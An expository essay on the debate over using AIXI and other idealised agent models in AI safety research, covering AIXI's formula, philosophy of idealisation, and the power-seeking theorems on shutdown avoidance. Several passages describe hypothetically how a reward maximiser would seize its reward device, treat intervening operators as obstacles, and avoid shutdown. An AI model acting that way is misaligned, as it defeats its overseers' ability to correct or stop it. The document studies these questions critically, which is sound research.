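# Whether idealised agent models such as AIXI help or mislead research on safe AI

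## AIXI and the dispute over using it

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that starts out knowing nothing about its world, acts on it, observes the results and collects as much reward as it can. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter offered it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) as a definition of the problem of artificial intelligence. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), his symbol for the probability distribution that the agent uses in place of knowledge. The agent considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives simpler programs more weight, and plans with unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it. AI safety researchers have studied it anyway, and have argued for years over whether they should.

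A short and unusually plain version of the argument took place in June 2015 on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI risk, in the comments under a post about something else. In that post, *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, Gooen and Shovelain tried to work out when safety research does more harm than good. "FAI" stands for Friendly AI, then the usual name for AI whose goals and behaviour are good for people; most researchers would now say "aligned". "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, by which they meant AI that could do all the intellectual work a human can. They assumed that the world will get a friendly AGI only if it finishes the research on friendliness before the research on general intelligence. A project that adds a little to friendliness research and a lot to general research therefore makes things worse. In one of their examples,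 the world still needs 200 units of general research and 2,000 units of friendliness research, so a project has to contribute at least ten units to friendliness for every unit it contributes to general AI. A rat simulation with a ratio of 6 fails, and a mathematics paper with a ratio of 11 passes.

One commenter questioned how anybody could understand Friendly AI without first understanding general AI. Another replied that researchers might solve the problem of friendliness before they can build a general AI. Mathematicians could define a class U of formal models that covers all general AI, and inside it a class F of the friendly ones. They might prove things about both classes, and even find a procedure that turns any member of U into a member of F, before anyone has a member of U that a real computer could run. Mathematicians already do something similar with graphs, using probabilistic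 arguments to show that graphs with certain properties exist even though nobody has constructed one.

The first commenter (the critic, from here on) did not trust this "for a second". The models in use at the time were AIXI and its relatives, and AIXI has no place to specify what the agent should value, because its reward arrives as a number among its perceptions. The critic thought the hard part was specifying those values in detail, not finding enough computing power, and that anyone who wanted to specify them would have to change the structure and abandon AIXI. The critic compared the problem to programming, where a programmer starts from a specification, writes the one program it calls for, and proves that the program obeys it. Nobody gets a correct program by writing a procedure that converts arbitrary programs into the right one. Friendly AI still lacks the specification that a programmer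 would start from.

The respondent conceded that U and F need not look like AIXI or involve utility functions (rules that give each outcome a number for how good it is). But people easily confuse a piece of mathematics with the phenomenon they hope it models, and a good discussion keeps the two apart. Toy models, which are deliberately simplified, sometimes help, but they can also lead nowhere or carry a mistaken preconception. The respondent asked whether the critic objected to these particular models or to modelling in general. The critic answered, "I very much favor bottom-up modelling based on real evidence", and contrasted this with mathematics that comes out neat because somebody imposed a preconception on the problem. The respondent replied, fairly, that everyone prefers real evidence to fake evidence.

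The critic and the respondent ended closer to agreement than they began. The critic granted that research on AIXI models is not "an active waste of time", but asked that people not generalise the flaws of AIXI-like models to every possible design. The critic also wanted researchers to look at agents outside von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theory, the standard axioms under which a rational agent maximises the expected value of some utility function. Agents that relax those axioms might be closer to how actual minds work, and to how people would want an artificial one to behave. The respondent agreed on both points, "modulo nitpicking", and had already agreed that nobody should define the field by assuming AIXI-likeness. The two cited no experiments in their forum exchange and left open how much of the field's attention AIXI deserves. The respondent's distinction is still worth keeping, because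 a person can accept every theorem about AIXI and reject every conclusion about real machines that others draw from it.

The dispute has continued since the thread. In *AIXI*, a reference page on the same forum, Yudkowsky and Muhia call the model "the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory". They mean that it is unrealistic, like the ideal bodies in a physics course, but that students have to be able to picture it before moving on to harder cases. The posts filed under that page include Rob Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* and Cole Wyeth's *Rebuttals for ~all criticisms of AIXI*, from 2025.

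### How AIXI works

Hutter observed that unlimited computing power would not make AI trivial. It would make optimal chess easy, but not driving a car, because nobody has defined the driving problem exactly. So he set out to give one exact definition of the problem that covers all tasks.

Hutter models an agent and its environment interacting in numbered cycles. In cycle *k*, the agent outputs an action and the environment responds with a percept, which consists of an observation (whatever the agent's sensors register) and a reward (a number). Both the action and the response can depend on everything that has happened so far. Hutter represents the agent and the environment as Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer. One tape carries actions to the environment and another carries percepts back. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot read, so the two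 interact only through actions and percepts. The agent's task is to maximise its total reward over *m* cycles, where *m* is large but finite because an infinite sum of rewards may have no definite value.

If the agent knew exactly how the environment worked, it would compare every possible course of behaviour and choose the one with the most reward. If the environment were partly random and the agent knew the probabilities, it would choose the course with the highest expected reward. Hutter calls this case AIμ, where μ (mu) stands for the true probabilities, and says himself that it is unremarkable. However, no agent starts out knowing μ.

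AIXI fills the gap with Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. Given a string of binary digits from an unknown source, the method treats every program that might be producing the string as a hypothesis about the source. Before any data arrive, each program gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a 3-bit program gets 1/8 and a 10-bit program gets 1/1024. No program can be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. These starting weights are called the universal prior. They depend on the reference machine, meaning the computer or programming language in which length is measured.

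As data arrive, the predictor discards every program whose output doesn't match them and rescales the weights of the remaining programs so that they add up to 1. The probability that the next digit is 1 is then the total weight of the remaining programs that output a 1 next, and the probability of a 0 is calculated the same way. This is Bayesian updating, in which a hypothesis gains probability in proportion to how well it predicted the evidence, in the special case where each hypothesis got the data either exactly right or wrong. A program can also represent chance by using some of its own bits as coin tosses. Each toss uses one bit, which halves the program's weight, matching the toss's probability of one half.

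Solomonoff induction only watches, whereas AIXI has to act, so its hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and return percepts. In the notation now usual, with *a* for actions, *o* for observations and *r* for rewards, AIXI's action in cycle *k* is

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\bigl[r_k+\cdots+r_m\bigr]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

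The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- *q* is a program, that is, a candidate environment, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, so 2 to the minus ℓ(*q*) is its weight.
- *U* is the reference machine that runs the program. The condition under the last sum admits only those programs that, on receiving the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, output exactly the percepts *o*₁*r*₁ to *o*ₘ*r*ₘ. The sum is therefore the total weight of all the environments that fit one complete history, past and future.
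- The square bracket holds the reward that the agent would collect along that history, from the present cycle *k* to the end of its life in cycle *m*.
- Each sum over *o* and *r* runs through the percepts that might come next and averages over them by weight. Each "max" picks the best action given everything seen up to that point. The dots stand for the same pair, a maximum and a sum, in each of the cycles between.
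- "arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum, which is the action AIXI takes.

The learning happens in the last sum, which excludes any program that contradicts the past. The planning happens in the alternating maxima and averages, which are calculated backwards. The calculation finds the best final action for every history that could lead up to it, then the best action one cycle earlier, assuming the best final action will follow, and so on back to the present. The weights in the formula are not normalised, but normalising them would divide every option's value by the same number and leave the best option unchanged.

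### Two environments, two actions

AIXI sums over infinitely many programs, but this example uses only two. Environment X has a program of 3 bits and environment Y a program of 5 bits, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Dividing each weight by the total, 5/32, gives 0.8 for X and 0.2 for Y. Action A gives a reward of 1 in X and 0 in Y, and action B does the reverse. The agent observes only its reward.

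With one cycle to go, A has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 and B has 0.2, so the agent takes A. If A gives no reward and the agent gets another turn, the program for X is eliminated because it predicted a reward of 1, and the weight of Y rescales from 0.2 to 1. B now has an expected reward of 1 and A has 0, so the agent switches to B. One failure is enough to make the agent switch because there are only two hypotheses and neither involves chance. The full AIXI would also have kept some longer programs in which A fails once and gives a reward afterwards.

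Planning two cycles ahead gives the same first move, and shows the maxima and averages at work:

| First action | If the environment is X (0.8) | If the environment is Y (0.2) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, then A again for 1 | 0, then B for 1 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 |
| B | 0, then A for 1 | 1, then B again for 1 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 |

If A gives a reward of 3 in both environments, while B gives 10 in Y and nothing in X, the better choice depends on how many cycles are left. With one cycle left, A is better, at 3 against 0.2 × 10 = 2. With two cycles left, taking A twice gives 6. Taking B first gives 10 and then 10 again if the environment is Y, or nothing and then 3 from switching to A if it is X, for an expected total of 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 3 = 6.4. So the agent tries B when it has time to use what it learns, and otherwise takes A. Hutter complained that the reinforcement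 learning algorithms of his day (methods that learn from reward by trial and error) had problems with this trade-off between exploring and using what is already known. AIXI has no separate rule for it. Its exploration follows from the expected-reward calculation, so how well it explores depends on the weights it gives to the possible environments.

### Why nobody can run it, and what AIXItl changes

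AIXI is uncomputable, meaning that no program can output its action for every possible history, however powerful the computer. The problem is the last sum in the formula, which requires finding out which programs fit the history by running them and checking their output. Some programs never output the next percept, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can tell a program that will never finish from one that is merely slow. Running more programs for longer does improve the estimate of this sum, so Hutter describes AIXI as "only asymptotically computable", and adds that this makes an implementation impossible.

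Hutter's answer was a bounded variant, AIXItl, where *t* limits computing time and *l* limits program length. It searches over programs for choosing actions, rather than applying AIXI's formula to a shorter list of environments. Each program is at most *l* bits long, runs for at most *t* steps per cycle, and outputs an action with an estimate of the reward it will go on to earn. Because an estimate might be far too high, AIXItl first searches for formal proofs that a program never overestimates, and admits only programs with such a proof. In every cycle, AIXItl runs the admitted programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter claims that AIXItl is more intelligent, by a formal ordering he defines, than any other agent within the same limits of time and length. This guarantee excludes programs whose estimates cannot be proved sound, however good those programs are.

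AIXItl's running time is of the order of *t* · 2^*l* per cycle, since there are about 2^*l* programs of length *l* and each may use *t* steps. Even with programs limited to 100 bits, about as long as a dozen characters of text, and a million steps each, which is very little computing, a cycle would take about 10³⁶ steps. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need some 40 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe, to choose one action. The search for proofs would take additional time. A commenter under Gooen and Shovelain's post raised this problem, complaining that AIXI "is cheating by assuming unbounded computational power", and that even AIXItl is optimal only if one overlooks an astronomically large additive constant. Researchers have run much cruder approximations on small problems, but AIXItl itself, like AIXI, remains theoretical.

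### Why a reward maximiser interested people working on Friendly AI

Hutter's design includes a reward so that people can judge the agent's behaviour, much as a teacher marks a student's work. He writes that people will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and that they will want to dictate what is good and what is wrong. He also writes that the goal of AI systems should be to be useful to humans.

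However, the formula only selects actions to maximise the expected sum of the numbers from *r*ₖ to *r*ₘ. It has no term for a teacher or for usefulness. If the numbers go up only when the operators are pleased, the formula selects actions that please them. But if taking control of the device that issues the numbers has a higher expected total, the formula selects that instead, and it treats operators who would intervene only as something that lowers the sum. This case worried people because it requires neither malice nor an error of reasoning. Yudkowsky and Muhia think that AIXI could, to a first approximation, solve every ordinary problem that any human being or intergalactic civilisation could. If such an agent does something terrible, the fault must therefore lie in what it maximises, not in a lack of ability.

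AIXI's other attraction was that a person can work out on paper what it would do. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, an essay answering the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky, describes the "Friendly AI programmer" as a specialist in seeing which mathematical structures correspond to what happens in the real world. Its example is someone who reads AIXI's specification, the Greek symbols as well as the English text, and sees what the machine would do. In the early 2000s, hardly any other proposal for general AI was definite enough to read this way.

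A commenter on Gooen and Shovelain's post asked whether the reason for "the continual use of AIXI" was that researchers assume the most powerful agent possible, treat it as an adversary, and try to tame it. Jessicat, a commenter who had defended such research, replied that this was roughly right, though she did not usually think of the agent as an adversary. The first commenter had meant "adversary" in the cryptographers' sense of something that will produce behaviour its makers do not want unless they can formally prove that it can't.

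## What a theorem about an idealised agent does and does not show

A researcher can work out from AIXI's formula what the agent would do. To conclude anything from this about a machine that a company might build, the researcher also needs the claim that the machine resembles AIXI in the respects that matter. Much of the disagreement about AIXI is over such claims. How much resemblance is needed depends on what sort of model AIXI is and what the researcher wants to do with it.

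### What kind of model AIXI is

"Toy model", "idealisation", "limit" and "thing to approximate" are different descriptions of AIXI, though they are easy to confuse. AIXI is an idealisation and the limit of a series of calculations that a computer could carry out, although no computer can run AIXI itself. It is a toy model only in a loose sense.

An idealisation is a falsehood knowingly adopted to make a problem tractable. Roman Frigg and Stephan Hartmann, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, distinguish leaving things out of a description from putting false things in. Describing a planet only by its position over time leaves out its other properties, while treating an ice rink as frictionless adds something false. A physicist can usually put the friction back and recalculate, but some models stop working when the false assumption is removed. No real machine has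 AIXI's unlimited computing power, and Hutter himself reduced that power when he defined AIXItl. Nor does any real machine have a private work tape like AIXI's, which nothing in the environment can read or damage. That assumption is much harder to remove, because the formula cannot represent an agent that its environment alters.

Toy models are idealised too, but they are also extremely simple. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) reserves the term for models that contain only a few causes and refer to a specific phenomenon. One of its examples is a solar system with a single planet. AIXI has few working parts (a prior, a reward, and a search for the best plan), but its hypotheses include every computable environment, so it is not simple. The earlier example with two environments and two actions is much closer to a toy model.

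Reutlinger and colleagues also ask whether a well-confirmed theory supports a model. Newtonian mechanics supports the model of a single planet, so a physicist knows why the model works and roughly how wrong it is. Other models have no such support, and some of them are best read as explaining how something could come about, without establishing how it does. AIXI lacks this support because it rests on probability theory and the theory of computation, which are sound mathematics but not a tested theory of how intelligent machines behave.

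A limit is what a series of systems gets closer and closer to, and Frigg and Hartmann summarise the philosopher Laymon's condition for drawing conclusions from one. As the systems' properties approach those of the limit, their behaviour must approach the limit's behaviour too. To see how this can fail, suppose an agent may press a button once, and pressing it in cycle *k* gives a reward of 1 − 1/*k*. An agent with a lifetime of 10 cycles does best to wait until the last one and collect 0.9, while an agent with 1,000 cycles waits until the last one and collects 0.999. Longer lifetimes keep bringing longer waits and higher rewards, but an agent with an endless lifetime that follows the same pattern waits forever and earns nothing. Frigg and Hartmann call this sort of case a singular limit, and a result about such a limit may be true of none of the systems in the series.

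AIXI is the limit of its own approximations, but the mathematics does not show whether the systems that companies train also approach AIXI as they improve. Cole Wyeth, who defends AIXI in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, grants in the discussion below the post that statements about AIXI will hold for real systems only asymptotically "at best".

The word "approximation" also causes confusion. Researchers can write small programs that approximate AIXI and observe how they behave, but those observations are of the small programs. The philosopher John Norton, whose view Frigg and Hartmann report, defines an approximation as an inexact description of the target itself, such as the statement that a pendulum takes roughly two seconds to swing. An idealisation describes a different system that stands in for the target. By this standard, a researcher who runs a crude version of AIXI to learn about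 language models has built a second stand-in, and still has to argue that it resembles a language model.

### What a model is good for

A model with false assumptions can do useful work, and some of that work needs hardly any realism.

Refuting a general claim is the easiest use of a theorem about an idealised agent, because one counterexample is enough. The agent in the earlier example played safe with one cycle left and gambled with two, which disproves the claim that an agent which plans further ahead always takes fewer gambles. No real agent has only two hypotheses, but the claim was about every agent, so the counterexample still holds. Narrowing the claim to agents that somebody could build would rule out AIXI as a counterexample, but not the agent with two hypotheses, which can be written in a few lines of code.

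A model can also expose a gap in a proposal. If someone proposes an AI that does what people want, a mathematician can ask what should replace the rewards *r*ₖ to *r*ₘ in AIXI's formula. If nobody has an answer, the proposal is incomplete, and a faster computer would not fix that. The critic in the 2015 exchange made this complaint about AIXI itself. A complete specification can still be impractical, like the exhaustive search that Claude Shannon described for chess in 1950.

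A model needs a little more realism to show that something is possible. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined agents of two colours, scattered at random over a grid. Each agent moves to an empty spot in its neighbourhood if fewer than about 30 per cent of its neighbours share its colour. After a few rounds, the grid separates into areas of one colour. Schelling took this to explain how segregation can arise among people who have no strongly racist attitudes and would prefer a mixed city. As Reutlinger and colleagues point out, the model ignores income and education, and it starts from a random arrangement that Chicago never had. It therefore can't establish what happened in Chicago, but it does show that segregation doesn't require strong prejudice, because agents with such rules could exist. AIXI is weaker evidence of possibility than Schelling's grid, because defining an uncomputable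 agent does not show that anyone can build it.

A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested using AIXI as a baseline and asking when, and how closely, agents trained by reinforcement learning behave like it. A baseline doesn't have to be realistic, as long as researchers can work out how it would perform on the same task and measure the gap between it and the agent. For AIXI, this limits the comparison to problems small enough for its performance to be estimated well.

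Prediction is the most demanding use of an idealised model, because the model has to contain whatever produces the behaviour in the real system, in roughly the right proportions. Reutlinger and colleagues accept that most toy models are not suited to precise quantitative predictions.

A model that works well for an undemanding purpose can mislead people when they use it for a demanding one. Pfleiderer (2020), in *Chameleons*, complains that economists regularly make this mistake. He calls models "chameleons" when their assumptions have "dubious connections to the real world" but people apply their conclusions to the actual economy without enough criticism. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, reproduces his account of how they begin. An economist builds a "bookshelf model", whose terms seem to refer to real things and whose assumptions are not absurd enough for readers to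 dismiss at once. If anyone later objects to the assumptions, defenders reply that nobody should judge a model by its assumptions, or that all models deserve equal standing until a decisive test. AI safety research is exposed to the same problem because researchers have given narrower mathematical meanings to ordinary words such as "agent", "reward", "power" and "shutdown".

Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, object to Pfleiderer's remedy of putting models through a "reality filter" before taking them seriously. They would rather test the models against data than reject them in advance. That is reasonable advice for economists and for anyone making claims about today's AI systems, since both can get data to test against. It helps less with claims about agents far more capable than any that exist, because those claims can't be tested until such agents are built.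 Until then, researchers can do little more than examine the assumptions.

### From a theorem to a conclusion

An argument from a model to real AI systems has four parts: a theorem, the assumptions under which it holds, a transfer claim, and a conclusion about the real system. The transfer claim is that some real system satisfies the assumptions, or departs from them only in ways that mean the result still holds. A proof can establish the theorem, but it does not make the transfer claim any more likely, because that claim is about the world. Some researchers hope to support the transfer claim for all capable agents at once with coherence arguments, which are attempts to derive utility maximisation from consistent choice.

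People often treat these parts as one. The respondent in the 2015 exchange called this "motte and bailey", after a type of medieval castle whose occupants lived in an enclosed yard (the bailey) and retreated under attack to a tower on a mound (the motte). Someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when criticised, and returns to the bold one once the critic has left. Here the bold claim might be that advanced AI will stop people from switching it off, and the modest one that optimal policies in a certain class of models avoid a state labelled "shutdown".

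A careful paper can prove a theorem about an idealised agent, and its readers can then repeat an unsupported conclusion about real AI, without anyone intending to mislead. Critics can make the reverse mistake if they show that the conclusion does not follow and then write as though they had refuted the theorem.

### The power-seeking theorems

Several researchers had argued informally that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. Others replied that this argument attributes human instincts to machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to replace both intuitions with proofs.

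The setting is a Markov decision process. An agent moves among a finite number of states, always knows which state it is in, and gets a reward that depends on the state. The next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats. Like AIXI, this agent always finds the best plan, but unlike AIXI, it has nothing to learn about its environment and uses no universal prior.

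In a small example, an agent can either shut down, which is final, or go on to a hub, from which it must move to one of three other final states. The rewards for the four end states are drawn independently from the same distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Only the end state's reward counts, and delay does not reduce it, so the optimal policy goes to the end state with the highest reward. If shutdown gets 0.7 and the other three get 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, the agent goes to the hub and then to the state worth 0.9. Each end state is equally likely to be the best, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown in 3 cases out of 4. With 999 end states beyond the hub, it would avoid shutdown 999 times in 1,000. The agent does not need to fear death to behave this way, since shutdown is only one of many options.

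Turner and colleagues do not need independent draws for their general result. They take any assignment of rewards to states and consider every way of rearranging those rewards among the states. If the four end rewards are 5, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 arrangements, and the 5 goes to shutdown in 6 of them and to another end state in 18. Whenever an arrangement makes shutdown the best option, swapping shutdown's reward with that of another end state makes that other state best. The arrangements that favour shutdown therefore never outnumber those that favour the alternatives. This counting is what they mean by optimal for "most" reward functions.

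Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over reward functions, of the best an agent can achieve from that state. In the small case, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw between 0 and 1, and the hub has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. "Power" here means having good options left, not control over other people, and they write that they do not yet formally understand when agents that seek it would disempower others. Seeking power is not always optimal, even in this sense. In one of their examples, the action that leads to more power is optimal with probability 1/3, and another action with probability 2/3, because the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions.

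The whole argument about AI systems that resist shutdown, in its four parts, is roughly this:

| Part | In the power-seeking argument |
|---|---|
| Theorem | If delay costs nothing and the agent could stay for good in at least two other states, most arrangements of the rewards make it optimal to avoid a given shutdown state. |
| Assumptions | The states are finite in number and the agent observes them fully. Shutdown is a single state. Every arrangement of rewards counts equally. The policy is optimal. |
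| Transfer claim | Advanced AI systems will behave enough like optimal policies, in situations with this structure, and their goals will favour shutdown no more often than a random arrangement would. |
| Conclusion | Advanced AI systems will tend to stop people from shutting them down. |

Turner and colleagues warn that their results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and they say they expect, but have not shown, that the results extend beyond optimal policies. They also write that agents of the kind they study "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". This claim goes further than the small case, where shutdown is an option the agent can choose or decline and nobody is trying to impose it. A model of resistance would also need an operator with a switch, and actions by which the agent could obstruct the operator.

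### What happens when the assumptions change

The figure of 3 in 4 depends on the assumptions about rewards, delay and the description of the states. Each row below changes one thing in the small case and keeps the policy optimal:

| Change | How often the optimal policy avoids shutdown |
|---|---|
| None | 3/4 |
| The reward for shutdown comes from the range 0 to 2, the others still from 0 to 1 | 3/8 |
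| The three other end states always share one reward | 1/2 |
| The modeller divides shutdown into three end states, each with its own reward | 1/2 |
| Only the very next reward counts, and the hub has a reward from the same distribution | 1/2 |
| The designer gives shutdown 1 and the other end states 0 | Never |

The second row follows from a calculation. Half the time, the reward for shutdown is above 1, and shutdown is certain to be best. The other half of the time, shutdown is one of four options that are equally likely to be best, so it is best in a quarter of those cases. Shutdown is therefore best with probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, and another option is best with probability 3/8.

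The fourth row corresponds to an objection that another researcher raised in an online discussion. A modeller can add a record of past actions to the description of each state, which turns a decision process into an equivalent one where no state has more power than another. This changes how outcomes are counted but not the agent's situation. So anyone making a transfer claim also has to justify the counting, and explain why shutdown should count as one outcome when everything else counts as many. In many cases they can reasonably answer that a stopped machine can do very little and that most people's goals do not distinguish between ways of being off. But this answer relies on knowledge of actual goals, which the proof leaves out.

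The last row is the most important for AI safety, because people choose rewards for a purpose. The theorem remains true when a designer rewards shutdown, because that arrangement is among the minority. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be likelier in practice than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they suspect that a function without bad incentives may be hard to find. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls the problem "designer neutrality". He argues that if the theorem takes no account of what designers do, people learn at most that designers should use some judgement. That seems right, but the lesson is still worth knowing, because a designer who gives no thought to shutdown should not expect it to be the best option by luck.

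Thorstad also thinks that the usual conclusion is stronger than anything the theorems could establish. Even if power helps with many goals, agents may not pursue it, and those that do may not pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. In Turner's framework, those values would be part of his reward function, which would give a low reward to states in which he has robbed a bank. The example is therefore consistent with the theorem, but it gives a further reason to ask which reward functions AI systems will actually have.

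Without the assumption of an optimal policy, the rewards alone no longer determine what the agent does. Suppose that the agent learns by trial and error, tries shutdown first, gets 0.6, and never finds out that 0.9 was available beyond the hub. It may always shut down from then on. Another agent with the same rewards might try the hub first and never shut down. Predicting an agent's behaviour therefore also requires knowing how its training went. Turner and colleagues give a related example in an appendix. An agent can go to a place with two end states, both easy to find, or to a place with three, two of which lie behind single actions hidden among 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ others. An optimal policy finds the hidden actions at once. An agent that has to search for them almost certainly never will, so it has fewer usable end states in the second place than in the first.

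In an online discussion of the result, a critic told Turner that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided, because the best possible policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and would need infinite computing power. The critic described an optimal policy as a cheat sheet rather than a skill, and made the same complaint about AIXI, calling it "brute force search" that only looks like intelligence in the infinite limit. Turner replied at the time that a physicist who starts with a spherical cow and then considers which differences matter is better off than one who refuses to think about spherical cows. The critic answered that some simplified models leave the people who study them understanding less than before, and that Turner had not shown that his was useful.

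Turner later agreed, writing that the critic had been "very right", that he himself had been "very wrong to disagree", and that ignoring the point had made his work much less useful. He did not withdraw the theorems, but he now thinks they bear on the goals a system might have internally and use in planning, rather than on optimal policies for the reward its designers specify. This requires a different transfer claim, whose supporters need evidence that training produces systems that plan towards internal goals, and some idea of how those goals are distributed. The critic had doubted both, and suggested that training might be good at producing agents that follow rules but bad at producing agents that plan towards outcomes.

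Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, had already tried to drop the assumption of optimality. They accept that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, and instead assume a weaker condition called retargetability. Roughly, a way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings, such as which outcome earns the reward, redirects it to different outcomes. They prove that this is enough to produce a tendency to seek power, and they find retargetability in many kinds of decision-making, including some that involve learning. This makes the transfer claim easier to defend, because engineers retarget their systems all the time. It does less to address the last row of the table, because being able to aim a system at many outcomes does not determine which one a designer will choose.

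### Whether flaws and solutions carry over

The critic in the 2015 exchange asked people not to extend the flaws of AIXI-like models to every possible AI. This is logically correct, since one bad agent proves that not all agents are good but doesn't show how many others are bad. But it is too crude as a rule for research, because agents can be more or less like AIXI, and the label "AIXI-like" does not identify what causes the flaw.

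Whether an argument about a flaw in AIXI applies to another design depends on the assumptions the argument uses. AIXI is uncomputable because it weighs all programs. A chess program does not do this, so it does not share the flaw. The argument that AIXI would seize the device that issues its rewards assumes that the agent's goal is a signal it receives, that it plans to maximise that signal, and that it knows a way to take control of the device. This argument does not depend on the universal prior or unlimited computing power, so it applies to any design with those three features, but not to a design that lacks one of them.

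By the same reasoning, a solution that works for AIXI works for other designs only if they have the features it depends on. Solutions tend to depend on more features than flaws do, because a flaw needs only one way of going wrong, while a guarantee of safety has to exclude them all. A solution can also depend on the agent calculating exactly. Suppose that carrying on has an expected reward of 0.8, and the designers offer 0.801 for shutting down on request. An agent that calculates exactly will always accept. An agent whose estimate of the 0.8 may be off by up to 0.05 in either direction, with every error equally likely, will refuse in 49 per cent of cases. An offer of 0.9 would have worked for both agents. A flaw can also persist despite such errors. For example, if seizing the reward device is worth 10 and leaving it alone is worth 1, an error of 0.05 does not change the agent's choice.

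Wyeth draws a similar line for AIXI in general. He hopes to carry over to real systems only the guarantees that survive constant factors, meaning fixed amounts by which a real system falls short of the ideal. He thinks such factors would probably spoil an attempt to give an AI exactly the right values, so AIXI leads him to think more about controlling AI systems than about aligning them.

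## The argument for solving the problem with unlimited computing power first

Few of the safety researchers who studied AIXI expected anybody to build it. They valued it as an unbounded solution, meaning a fully specified procedure that would solve a problem given unlimited computing power, and they wanted more solutions of that kind. Yudkowsky's case for looking for them, in a reference page called *Unbounded analysis*, has two premises and a conclusion about method:

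1. Anyone who cannot state a program that would solve a problem with unlimited computing power is confused about the problem.
2. Nobody can state such a program for an AI that is good for people.
3. Researchers should therefore break that problem into parts and look for unbounded solutions to the parts.

Part of the first premise is true by logic alone, because any program that solves a problem on a real computer would also solve it on an unlimited one. If no program can solve the problem with unlimited computing power, then none can solve it with less. The claim about confusion is stronger, and Yudkowsky supports it with the history of computer chess.

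### Poe, Shannon and Deep Blue

The Mechanical Turk was a machine that supposedly played chess by clockwork. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe published an essay arguing that a person was hiding inside it. He was right, and he studied the Turk's outward appearance to work out where the person was hidden. But he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculating machine like Charles Babbage's follows necessarily from the previous one, so gears can carry it out, whereas in chess neither a player's move nor the opponent's reply is determined by the position. Poe concluded that a mind must be operating the Turk, and he thought this could be proved without looking at the machine.

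Poe was right that the difficulty lies in the number of possible moves and replies, but it did not occur to him that a machine could check them all. Claude Shannon explained in 1950 how it could. The machine lists every legal move, every reply to it, and so on until each line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. The list is finite because a game ends in a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The machine then works backwards, much as AIXI's formula does, choosing the best move on its own turns and assuming that its opponent makes the reply that is worst for the machine. This gives perfect play, but if each player has about 30 legal moves at a time, there are some 10¹¹⁸ ways to play 40 moves each.

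Shannon went on to methods that a real computer could use, such as searching a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions by counting pieces. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 47 years later. Its designers needed faster hardware and new ideas, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. In Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, a dialogue that retells the story, one speaker admits that a practical solution may come decades after an unbounded one. He claims only that Shannon, unlike Poe, understood what work a chess program has to do.

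The example is convincing, but chess is a favourable case. The rules already define winning, so Shannon only had to supply a procedure, and practical chess programs turned out to resemble it. A reader of the dialogue doubted that this is typical and offered sorting as a counterexample. With unlimited power, a computer can sort a list by trying every possible order until it finds one that is sorted. A list of 20 items has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and practical sorting programs don't work this way. Another reader replied that even this method is progress for someone who previously couldn't sort a list at all. Writing it requires an exact definition of "sorted", which is worth having, but the method hardly helps with sorting quickly.

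### A computer the size of Jupiter

Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the argument to choose research problems in *MIRI's Approach* (2015). He asked what researchers would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". He then kept the problems that mathematicians could make progress on now, that ordinary AI research would probably neglect, and that people could not safely leave to a machine.

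In Soares's main example, a programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and some robotic factories, and wants it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. The programmer does not mind what the machine takes apart to get the carbon. Soares writes that even for a goal this simple, nobody knows what program to write.

He contrasts this with an indestructible box that shows a picture, asks questions about it and scores the answers. A programmer could solve that problem by brute force with a bounded version of AIXI, which would only need each hypothesis to predict the score and would never have to look inside the hypotheses. The box has to be indestructible because the program might otherwise find that the best plan is to break it open and tamper with the score.

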